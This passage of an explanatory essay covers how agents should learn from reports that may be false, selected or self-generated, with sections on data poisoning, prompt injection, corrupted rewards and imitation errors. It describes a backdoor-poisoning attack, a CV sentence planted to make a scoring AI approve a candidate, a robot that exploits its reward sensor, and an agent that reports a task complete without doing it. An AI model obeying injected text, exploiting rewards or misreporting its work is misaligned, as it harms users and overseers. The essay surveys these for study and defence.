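| 49% | 2.1 degrees |

No amount of data removes this error, and no other method can do better in the worst case. Diakonikolas and Kane sketch the proof. Suppose the true temperature is either 20 degrees or about 20.28. The two bell curves overlap so much that an adversary who controls 10% of the readings can make the overall distributions identical by adding high readings in the first case and low ones in the second. Any estimate must then be wrong by at least 0.14 degrees in one of the cases.

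*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) cites a result about using the median to estimate the center of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a small fraction ε of the n readings are false, the median's squared error is of order 1/n + ε². More data shrinks only the first term. Once n is well above 1/ε² (100 readings if 10% are false, 10,000 if 1% are), finding the source of the false readings helps more than collecting new ones.

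These figures depend on knowing that the honest readings follow a bell curve. If the agent knows only that their variance is limited, the unavoidable error is of order √ε. For 1% contamination, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation instead of a hundredth. If 1% of the honest readings lay ten standard deviations to one side, they would move the mean by that much, and the agent couldn't tell them from planted ones.

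Planted cases are even harder to detect in data with many dimensions. With 10,000 independent measurements per case, each with a standard deviation of 1, a genuine case typically lies about 100 units from the centre, so a planted case at that distance doesn't stand out. But if 1% of the cases are planted at that distance in the same direction, they shift the mean by about 1 unit. Diakonikolas and Kane describe algorithms, first published in 2016, that find such patterns in a reasonable time and keep the error from growing with the number of dimensions.

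If an agent has many thermometers and knows that 1% of them are false, it can gather enough readings to distinguish 20 degrees from 25 as confidently as it likes, although it can never distinguish 20 from 20.01. With only one channel that has a 1% chance of being false, a forger may have written everything the agent observes through it, so the cap applies to every question the agent uses the channel to answer.

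### Poisoned training data

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier studies of *data poisoning* assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, as in Huber's model. On that assumption, an attacker would need to plant more documents to affect a larger model, because larger models train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, which would make the model produce gibberish when it saw a certain trigger but behave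 normally the rest of the time. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The small percentages are less surprising because the attack relies on a trigger that never appears in clean documents. Close to 100% of the data on what should follow the trigger is therefore contaminated, however much other text there is. A well-covered subject would also have many genuine documents about it, so the finding doesn't show that 250 planted documents could change a model's view of, say, a famous historical event.

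When Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the behaviour in the main experiment was deliberately simple.

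### Fabricated evidence shown to AI agents

Fabricated material can also reach a model after training, in the data it consults to answer a question. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 leading models whether the price of an asset would be higher after a set period, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. On 40 such questions, they gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators.

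A second experiment, on 24 events, tested whether the panel had to be genuine. The fabricated figures came from the same asset on another date and were adjusted to be consistent with one another.

| What the models saw | How often they gave a probability |
|---|---|
| A short genuine panel | 24.5% |
| A full genuine panel | 37.6% |
| A full panel with six fabricated indicators | 38.3% |
| A full panel with every figure fabricated | 36.8% |

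The models' mistake was to answer with a panel when they would have declined without one, since even the genuine panel was nearly worthless for predicting the price. Treating the genuine and fabricated panels alike was not in itself a mistake, because the models could not have detected the fabrication.

The result is narrower than the averages suggest. Four models never gave a probability, three nearly always did, and most of the effect came from three Claude models. Aggarwal also counts any probability as a commitment, even one close to 50%. Counting only those at least 15 points away from 50% reduces the 54.0% in the first experiment to 7.5%. The panels therefore had a much larger effect on whether models answered than on how confident their answers were. Telling the models to decide first whether the question was answerable reduced the 54.0% to 10.2%.

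Models also give weight to fabrications they can detect. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes gave a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, based on 2,400 people, when the width should have been about 3.5 points. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But when they combined the four sources into one estimate, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to a lone dissenter's influence as valid ones did. That figure is an average over three subjects, and in one of them the models rarely found the flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone.

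Prompting models to check the statistics didn't solve the problem. It made some models trust the impossible numbers less, but those models generally came to trust valid numbers less too. Discounting all reports equally doesn't help an agent identify the forged ones.

Another approach is to decide in advance which evidence counts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built a benchmark in which an AI agent makes a decision for a client, such as choosing an investment, while outsiders add material such as fabricated endorsements. The correct decision is the one the client's authorised evidence supports. Training small models against this standard raised their accuracy by up to 29 percentage points. The standard suits the benchmark because its designers made sure the added material carried no valid information. Outside the benchmark, an unauthorised warning may be true, and an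 agent that gives it no weight is assuming that p, the forger's chance of sending it, is far larger than the chance of an honest warning.

### Instructions that arrive as data

A recruiter asks an AI system to score job applications, and one CV contains a sentence telling the system to approve the candidate. The system has learned only that the CV contains this sentence. The recruiter didn't write it, and it would be there whatever the recruiter wanted, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about the recruiter's wishes. It may be evidence about the candidate's honesty. A system that obeys the sentence makes the same kind of error as naive conditioning, because it acts on what a message says and ignores how the message reached it. This is *prompt injection*, and the example comes from David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National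 Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025.

Language models are prone to this because the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents reach the model as one sequence of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem as one of a long series of security flaws in which one channel carries both commands and data. Databases had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. That fix relies on a grammar that marks what is a command, which ordinary language lacks.

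Developers label the parts of the text by source, but models don't reliably use the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models also rely on the type of task a passage describes and how close it is to the beginning of the text. All of these cues are weak evidence of who wrote a passage, because an impostor can easily imitate them. A label the application attaches is much better evidence, since the author of a web page can't change it.

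Many defences rely on *provenance*, the record of a text's source and the channel it arrived through. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several such defences. Some mark retrieved text so that the model doesn't mistake it for an instruction. Others train the model to take instructions only from a designated channel, or to prioritise the more trusted of two sources.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build the labels into the model. The application tags each piece of text as the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's input or outside content. The model combines the tag with its internal representation of the text, and a learned adjustment reduces the influence of outside content on the model's output. The aim is for the model to use outside content as information without following instructions in it. In their tests,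 almost no attacks succeeded on four data sets, and the model also resisted attacks designed with full knowledge of its workings.

The method depends on accurate labels. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the conversation, the application may record the email as the user's own words. If the model copies a planted sentence into its notes, the sentence may later appear labelled as the model's own output. A defence against commands also doesn't protect against false statements of fact. A web page that gives the wrong price for a product contains no command, so the agent still has to judge how likely it is that someone planted the figure.

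OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) notes that attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people, so filtering out malicious text becomes as hard as detecting lies. It recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, as a shop limits the refunds a clerk can give. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. The rule works even if the agent's beliefs about the email are wrong, but it also prevents the agent from doing useful things in response to honest emails.

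In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software-security organisation OWASP, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Reward as a report

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers that score its behaviour. A reward is also a report of how good the agent's situation really is by its designers' standards, and it may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Nobody forged this reward, but the effect is the same, because it would be high whatever the true value of standing there.

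Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations could be corrupted in any way, it can't learn what is truly good. Suppose a robot has 100 hours to divide between showering and baking. In one world, each hour of baking is worth 1 and each hour of showering 0. In another, the values are reversed. Different faults in the robot's sensor make the readings identical in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true totals in the two worlds therefore add up to 100, which means it gets 50 or less in at least one of them, while a robot that knew the truth would get 100. In general, when any form of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss relative to an agent that knows the truth is at least half of the largest possible loss.

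Assuming that corruption is rare doesn't help enough. Suppose there are ten risky situations, most with a fairly high true reward, and the sensor is wrong in at most two. A Bayesian agent that knows all this and tries to maximise the true reward can still end up permanently in a situation worth 0.1 when another is worth 1. It can learn the reported reward of every situation, but not which reports are false. This is a worst case, and an agent with an accurate prior over faults would do well on average. But observing more rewards would never correct a bad prior, as with the survey of drug users who don't reply.

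An agent can partly protect itself against false reports by choosing at random among situations with high reported rewards, rather than choosing the highest. If 100 situations have reported rewards of at least 0.9 and at most five of those reports are false, a random choice gives an expected true reward of at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The highest report may be one of the false ones. Random choice works only if good situations greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

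Cross-checking can do better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation, so a faulty sensor is the only witness to its own error. Suppose there are two situations, each truly worth 0 or 1, and the sensor is faulty in at most one of them. The agent finds a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second:

| Where the agent can learn each reward | Reports | True values that remain possible |
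|---|---|---|
| Only in the situation itself | 0 for the first, 1 for the second | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) |
| In both situations | 0 and 1, from each | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would require the sensor to be faulty in both places. In general, if the sensor is faulty in at most q situations, the agent can learn a situation's true reward if it can check that situation from one place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places. With more than 2q reports, the false ones are always a minority.

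An agent could get such reports from a person who evaluates situations other than the current one, or from stories about how people judge different actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives a report. That assumption fits a faulty sensor but not a supervisor who is mistaken about showers, because the agent will hear the same mistake wherever it asks.

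## When modelling the speaker is too hard to compute

Grünwald and Halpern's computer system, which tracks a disease among 100 people, can't list all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states. It could instead store the statements it receives, such as "person 12 is sick or person 40 is healthy" and "at least 7 people have the disease", and work out which states are consistent with them. But Grünwald and Halpern point out that this check may be hard, and that there may be too many statements to store.

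Naive conditioning alone requires that much computation. In the sophisticated space, the system also has to account for what the source might have said instead. There are 9,900 statements of the form "person i is sick or person j is healthy" about two different people, so there are about 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of ten. The system needs the likelihood of only the sequence it heard, but it has to compute it for each of the 10³⁰ states. A simple protocol can reduce this work. If the source only ever talks about the number of sick people, and that number alone determines what it says, the system can sort the states into 101 groups, one for each possible number.

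A protocol can also be easy to run but hard to reverse. Websites protect passwords with a *one-way function*, which turns a password into a string of characters in a fraction of a second but is impractical to reverse. Suppose the state is a long random password and the report is the resulting string. An agent that knows the function can compute the likelihood of the report under any password it thinks of, which will be 1 or 0. Bayes' rule puts nearly all the probability on one password, but the agent can't find out which.

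With continuous quantities, the calculation may be impossible even with unlimited time. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) describes a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1 that a program can generate to any accuracy, although no program can calculate the distribution of the first given the second. A program that did so could be used to solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether any given program will ever finish, and no program can solve it. Adding smooth, independent noise to the second number makes the calculation possible. Many real measurements contain such noise, which helps explain why statisticians rarely run into the problem.

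### Trolling a mathematician

The problem is different when the reports are sentences with logical consequences. Researchers first studied it for mathematical sentences, using *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program can list every theorem of Peano arithmetic by going through all possible proofs in order of length. Logicians call a set that a program can list *computably enumerable*. A set is *computable* if a program can always determine, in a finite time, whether a given item belongs to it. The set of theorems is not computable, because a sentence that hasn't appeared on the list may still appear later.

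No program can do even the easier task of sorting all sentences into two piles, with every provable sentence in the first, every refutable one (a sentence whose negation is provable) in the second, and the rest in either. If such a sorter existed, someone could write a program D that runs it on the sentence "D prints 0". D prints 1 if the sorter puts the sentence in the provable pile, and 0 if the sorter puts it in the refutable pile. Peano arithmetic can prove what any program that finishes has printed. So if D prints 0, the sentence is provable but is in the refutable pile, and if D prints 1, it is refutable but is in the provable pile.

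This makes an agent with computable beliefs easy to manipulate. Suppose it gives an unsettled sentence A a probability of 60%. Someone finds a theorem B that the agent doesn't yet recognize as true, and shows it a proof that A implies B:

| Possibility | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 38% |
| A and not B | 35% | 0% |
| not A | 40% | 62% |

The proof is sound, since anything implies a theorem, but the agent has become less confident of A. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* calls this *trolling* and proves that it can go on forever. If A is unsettled, there is always a theorem B that the agent thinks at most 50% likely given A, because otherwise its probabilities would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Each such proof at least halves the odds of A, so ten of them take A from 60% to below 0.15%. Proofs that "not A" implies various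 theorems raise the probability of A again. A milder version happens to real mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox), and learning this may make someone doubt the axiom.

The agent in this example conditions on the content of each proof and ignores who chose it. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* shows that modelling the troll, as a buyer allows for a clever arguer, fails even when the troll mechanically goes through all the theorems B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, proving that A implies each one. The model is meant to make the agent expect more proofs against A, so that it has no reason to change its mind when they arrive. But to stop its belief in A from collapsing, the agent would have to give a positive probability to A and all of those implications being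 true together. It would then give a positive probability to all the theorems being true together, which a computable and coherent agent can't do. Even an agent with far more computing power than the troll can protect itself only by having beliefs that no program can compute, giving up coherence, or using predictions too weak to become certain of a consistent pattern.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists trolling. It gives every sentence a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The agent assumes that nature draws sentences at random according to these weights, skipping any that can be shown to contradict earlier draws using simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence is the chance that nature ever draws it. When someone proves a sentence, the agent conditions on nature having drawn that sentence next. It therefore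 conditions on having received a report, and it assumes a very simple reporting protocol.

If A is unsettled, nature could always draw it next, so A's probability can't fall below its weight, and it can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not A". The probabilities also converge to values that depend only on which sentences are eventually proved, not on their order. But the protection is weak for most sentences. At most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more, and a troll can still push the probabilities of the others very close to 0 or 1 for a while. The agent also never learns about the speaker, so even after a thousand proofs chosen to discredit A, it still expects the next sentence to be a random draw.

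### Four conditions that conflict

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that some such price is unavoidable. A listener hears a series of statements from a speaker and updates on the fact that the speaker made them, as a Bayesian should. According to Demski's argument, the listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

1. *Rich hypotheses.* For any computably enumerable set of statements, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
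2. *Belief in honesty.* The listener distinguishes "X" from "the speaker claims X", but is certain of X if the speaker claims it. The speaker may leave things out but never says anything false.
3. *Minimal consistency.* The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to at most 1.
4. *Computable beliefs.* A program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

The proof assumes the first three conditions and shows that the fourth fails. Because the listener's hypotheses are rich, it gives some probability to a speaker who lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and nothing else, in a particular order. Suppose this probability is one in a million, and the speaker does begin to list them. If each statement is on average twice as likely under this hypothesis as under the alternatives, 21 statements raise the hypothesis's probability to about 68%.

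Take any theorem T that the speaker hasn't mentioned yet. The hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim T at some definite time, perhaps in a billion years, so the listener is at least 68% confident that it will. The listener also believes that whatever the speaker claims is true, and so must already be at least 68% confident of T. By minimal consistency, the negation of T gets at most 32%. This holds for every theorem, so a program that could calculate the listener's probabilities could be used to build the sorter that can't exist, by putting every sentence above 50% in one pile and the rest in the other.

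Demski labels the result a theorem or conjecture and gives only a sketch of the proof, but the steps are simple and the conditions are weak. A listener can meet any three of them:

| Condition given up | A listener that meets the other three |
|---|---|
| Rich hypotheses | Uses Eisenstat's prior |
| Belief in honesty | Predicts the speaker's words, but keeps every sentence at 50% |
| Minimal consistency | Gives every sentence probability 1, including contradictory ones |
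| Computable beliefs | Has unlimited computing power |

The listener's trouble is that no computable joint distribution meets the first three conditions, even though the speaker is simple. A short program could list the theorems, and the listener could run the same program to predict every statement just before it arrives. If the listener had a computable joint distribution, conditioning would be routine, because the reports are separate statements. Ackerman and colleagues found a different kind of case, in which the joint distribution is computable and only the conditioning isn't.

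### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof doesn't require complete trust in the speaker, so it isn't undermined by the objection, which Demski considers, that nobody has such trust. If the listener gives every claim a 90% chance of being true, it must give each theorem a probability above 50% once it is more than 56% confident that the speaker is listing every theorem. The same is true for any fixed level of trust above 50%, because the listener's confidence that the speaker is listing every theorem can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

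The listener can avoid this problem by trusting the speaker less about harder claims, until its trust falls to 50% or below. This seems reasonable for human speakers, who make more mistakes with harder questions. But it prevents the listener from considering the simple hypothesis that everything the speaker says is correct. People think this about calculators, which are most useful for sums that people can't do themselves.

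The same problem can arise when the listener's beliefs are about physical objects and only the speaker's rule for choosing what to say is mathematical. Suppose there is an endless row of numbered boxes, each with a red or a blue ball inside. A speaker who has looked in the boxes runs every possible program, a few steps at a time. When program n prints 1, the speaker says that box n holds a blue ball, and when it prints 0, that box n holds a red one. The speaker says nothing about the other boxes. A listener who is confident of this rule and of the speaker's honesty should give more than 50% to blue for every box whose program will print 1, and more than 50% to red for every box whose program will print 0. Computing those probabilities would separate the programs that print 1 from those that print 0, which is impossible for the same reason as before.

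A defender of the Bayesian rule can also say that it describes an ideal agent, which sees all the logical consequences of its beliefs at once. The result doesn't refute that version of the rule, but it does mean that any agent with finite computing power needs guidance beyond the rule, even when the speaker is a simple program.

A more serious objection is that the result may have little to do with filtered evidence. The speaker in the proof eventually states every theorem, and it is impossible to predict everything a program will ever print, whether or not its output is honest. Honesty matters because it connects this problem to beliefs about the world. A listener who only predicts the next statement can run the speaker's program one step at a time, without working out what it will eventually print. But once the listener believes the speaker, what the speaker will say in a billion years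 affects what the listener should think is in a box today. The result is therefore a general obstacle to conditioning on having received a report, whether or not the reports are selected.

One response is to allow hypotheses that cover only some questions, as infra-Bayesianism does with its sets of distributions. Suppose Bob and Carol take turns asking an agent yes-or-no questions, and each reveals the correct answer afterwards. The agent can learn that revealed answers stay correct, and so remember them. It can also learn which program Carol follows, and run that program when she asks a question. To combine the two hypotheses, it would have to answer Bob's question by working out whether Carol will ever settle it, and that search might never end. The agent can instead use both hypotheses without working out everything they imply together.

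### Learning from a market instead of a model

Another response is to stop conditioning on a fixed prior. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them while a slow process proves theorems one by one. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy (one that a program can run in polynomial time) can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. This weakens the older requirement that nobody should be able to construct a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose.

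A troll can't keep a logical inductor's beliefs swinging forever. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader who bought at 40 and sold at 60 would make unlimited profits, so the swings must die out. A logical inductor also avoids the conflict between the four conditions. Each day's prices are computable, but a theorem's price only has to be above 50 cents eventually, and the prices the market approaches in the limit are not computable.

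Such a market could learn to play Monty Hall without a model of the host. Suppose it prices shares in the three doors over a long series of shows, and learns the results in the same way as it learns theorems. The player always picks door 1, and the host tosses a coin when he has a choice. When he opens door 3, shares in that door become worthless. If the market behaves like a naive conditioner, shares in the other two doors then cost 50 cents each. A trader can buy a share in door 2 whenever door 3 becomes worthless before the car appears. Over 300 such shows, the trader pays $150 and collects about $200. The profits would grow without limit if the price stayed at 50 cents, so the price has to move towards 67 cents. If the host favoured one door, the price would move towards the correct value for that host.

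The market didn't need a likelihood for the host's choice or an instruction to condition on "I saw door 3 open". The trader's rule still responds to the fact that the market has received information, as well as to the information itself. The final price also matches the one that a Bayesian with the right protocol would calculate. Logical induction therefore agrees with the Bayesian rule on the correct answer in Monty Hall, but it is a rival account of how an agent should reach such answers when it can't write down or compute the protocol, and it gives up exact consistency.

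For now the account is mostly theoretical. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The market also works only if the car's location is later revealed. In a single show, or in a series where the producers never open the last two doors, the trader with the better rule never collects any money and can't correct the price.

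## Data that depend on the agent's own actions

An agent that only observes can leave its own behaviour out of the protocol. Once an agent acts, its choices become part of the data it learns from, along with other people's choices, and they also determine which results it sees.

### Mistaking one's own choice for an expert's

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first full account of how this goes wrong in sequence models, including language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had described the underlying problem in 2010.

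In the paper's example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The records don't show where the prize was before the expert chose.

The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The model learns both facts, which makes it as good a predictor of the expert as it can be. Now it has to play by itself. It imitates the expert by picking a box at random, say box 1. In its records, opening box 1 always led to the prize, so it becomes certain that the prize is inside. It would have been just as certain about box 2. The right probability is still 1/2, because the model had no information about the prize when it chose:

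| Who opens box 1 | Likelihood if the prize is in box 1 | Likelihood if it is in box 2 | Probability that box 1 has the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| The model, at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% |

An agent can avoid this error by treating its own actions as *interventions*. A causal diagram of the records has three arrows. The first runs from the prize's location to the choice of box, because the expert knows the location. This makes the expert's choice evidence of the location. The other two run from the location and from the choice to what the opener finds. When the model chooses for itself, the location doesn't influence the choice, so the model should delete the first arrow and keep the other two.

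Judea Pearl's notation do(a) marks an action that an agent set in this way. Here s is the state, a is the action, and o is what the agent then observes. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

If the expert chose: P(s | a, o) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

If the agent chose: P(s | do(a), o) ∝ P(s) × P(o | s, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | s), the evidence from the choice itself, but the agent can still learn from the action's outcome.

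The agent has to know what causes what. If someone puts the prize in whichever box the agent opens, the agent's choice determines the prize's location, so the agent is right to be certain that the prize is in the box it chooses.

Interventions are consistent with the rule of conditioning on how a report arose. An agent that lists itself as the chooser, as in the second row of the table, gets 1/2 by ordinary conditioning. But P(a | s) cancels only if the agent still has all the information it acted on. If it opened box 1 because of a clue, then forgot the clue and has only a note that it opened box 1, the note is evidence of where the prize was.

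Repeated choices make the mistake worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own plays as the expert's, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that it, rather than any one of the others, is the best by 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 1/3, so even a losing play doubles them. The model settled on a bad machine in two of three runs, and in one of these it played that machine 19 times out of 20. When it treated its plays as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of the three runs.

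### Language models and their own earlier output

A language model continues a text that it has partly written. The people who wrote its training data knew facts they didn't write down, so a sentence like "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" was usually evidence about a menu. If the model guessed the sentence, treating it as evidence is an error. Ortega and colleagues expect this error to be small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden facts, and large when it doesn't.

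In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then give a final answer. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". When the prompt added no new information, Gemma 3 12B's final confidence was almost exactly right if its first answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible.

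Simple copying doesn't fully explain this. In an easier task, the experimenters sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. The model had given its first answer without writing out any reasoning, so seeing it again gave it no information it couldn't get from the question. A model that reasons at length and then loses access to that reasoning has a better reason to rely on its earlier answer.

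In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total and planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors the history contained, the less often the models, even very large ones, added the next number correctly, although the scoring allowed for a wrong previous total. For a system that predicts text, a history of wrong sums is evidence that the author is bad at addition. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the models no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns.

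*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a history of random button presses in which one press was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27B version did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute this tendency to training on recorded text. A frequent action is usually a good one when competent people produce the record, but these presses were random.

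All three results fit the self-delusion account, but none of them proves it. Models might also repeat themselves because repetition is common in text.

### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to remove the error through training. The model acts, an expert who knows the state says what they would have done, and the episode continues from the model's own action. The less probability the model gave to the expert's choice, the larger its penalty. With enough training, the model learns to treat its past actions as interventions.

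Recordings of the expert can't replace the live expert. If the model opens box 2 in an episode where the expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 won't help, because the prize was in box 2 that time. More recordings don't solve this, and the paper leaves learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

A training method popular in 2026, *on-policy self-distillation*, resembles the version with a live expert. A model attempts a task, and a copy of it that can see extra information, such as a worked solution, provides a target for every word. Su, Kumar and colleagues tried this in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) on agents that carry out tasks in simulated apps. It lowered the average score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 12.3 to 5.3, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 25.6.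 In one failure, the trained agent looked in the wrong place, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never set. *CEPO* (2026) likewise reports scores below the untrained model's on four of five benchmarks.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves that training can't make the student fully match such a teacher. In the box example, the teacher always opens the right box, while a student without the teacher's information can do no better than give each box a 50% probability. The gap is one bit of information per choice.

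Treating actions as interventions doesn't solve this problem either. An expert who knows the prize's location never looks for clues. A student that copies the expert therefore doesn't learn to look, even if it correctly keeps its probability at 1/2. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) connects the recent failures to earlier work on this "imitation gap". Su and colleagues got better results by adding a hint to the prompt on tasks the model usually failed, and rewarding the model only for success. This raised Qwen3-8B's average score to 27.4 in tests without hints.

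### Trying again what looked good

An agent can interpret its actions correctly and still never test its beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes a tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise, convinced that the sun wouldn't rise without it. The sun rises every day, as the tribe predicts, but it would also rise if the ritual were useless, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many mornings pass. The tribe could get evidence only by skipping the ritual.

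Less extreme habits can distort the data too. Suppose two options each pay 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise pay nothing. An agent tries each once, then retries the one that paid more, tossing a coin if they tie. It then works out each option's average payoff. For either option:

| First payoff | Chance of a second try | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.8125 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |

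The two rows are equally likely, so the expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. The agent usually tries again after a lucky first result, which tends to pull the average back down. After an unlucky one, it usually doesn't try again, so the average stays low.

Nie, Tian and colleagues prove a general version in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). They assume that better past results from an option never make the agent less likely to choose it, other things being equal. They also assume that when the agent passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Every option's average is then too low in expectation, unless the number of times the agent tries the option doesn't depend on that option's results. The theorem covers several standard methods of balancing exploration against reward. It also covers clinical trials that move patients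 towards treatments that look promising, so the averages from such trials can be too low for every treatment tested.

This bias is in the opposite direction to the one caused by a journal's preference for significant results, but one experiment can produce both. In the two-option example, the option tried twice has an expected average of 0.625, and the other has 0.25. Someone who hears only about the option tried twice will therefore overestimate it, even though each option's average is too low when taken over many runs of the experiment.

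A Bayesian who has the full record does not need to correct for how the agent chose its options. Those choices depended only on payoffs already in the record, so their probabilities cancel out of the posterior, as they do for a stopping rule. Suppose the Bayesian's prior treats every payoff probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, independently for each option. An option that has been tried once and paid 1 then has an estimated payoff probability of 2/3. Among many options with payoff probabilities drawn from that prior, those with this record do have an average payoff probability of 2/3.

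This guarantee applies to options drawn from the prior. If both options pay half the time, the Bayesian's estimates also average slightly too low, at about 0.49. An agent that needs an average that is unbiased whatever the true payout rates are can sometimes use inverse-probability weighting, provided that every option always had some chance of being selected. Nie and colleagues also consider holding out some results so that they play no part in choosing what to try next.

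### Records of choices made for hidden reasons

The Bayesian loses this protection if whoever made the choices saw something the learner can't see. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. A doctor can tell which patients are frail and gives most of them the drug, but the records don't mention frailty.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
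|---|---|---|
| Frail | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Robust | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

A learner that sees only the bottom row will conclude that the drug does harm. But if it gave the drug to all 1,000 patients, 70% would recover, compared with 60% if it gave it to nobody. The doctor's choices don't cancel here, because they depend on frailty, which also affects recovery. More records would only make the figures in the bottom row more precise. If the doctor wrote down who was frail, the learner could compare patients within each row.

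Testing the learner's predictions on new records from the same doctor wouldn't reveal the error, because 58% and 72% would be accurate for those records. *Do-JEPA* (2026) raises this problem for *world models*, which AI systems use to predict the results of possible actions. In its artificial benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action takes effect.

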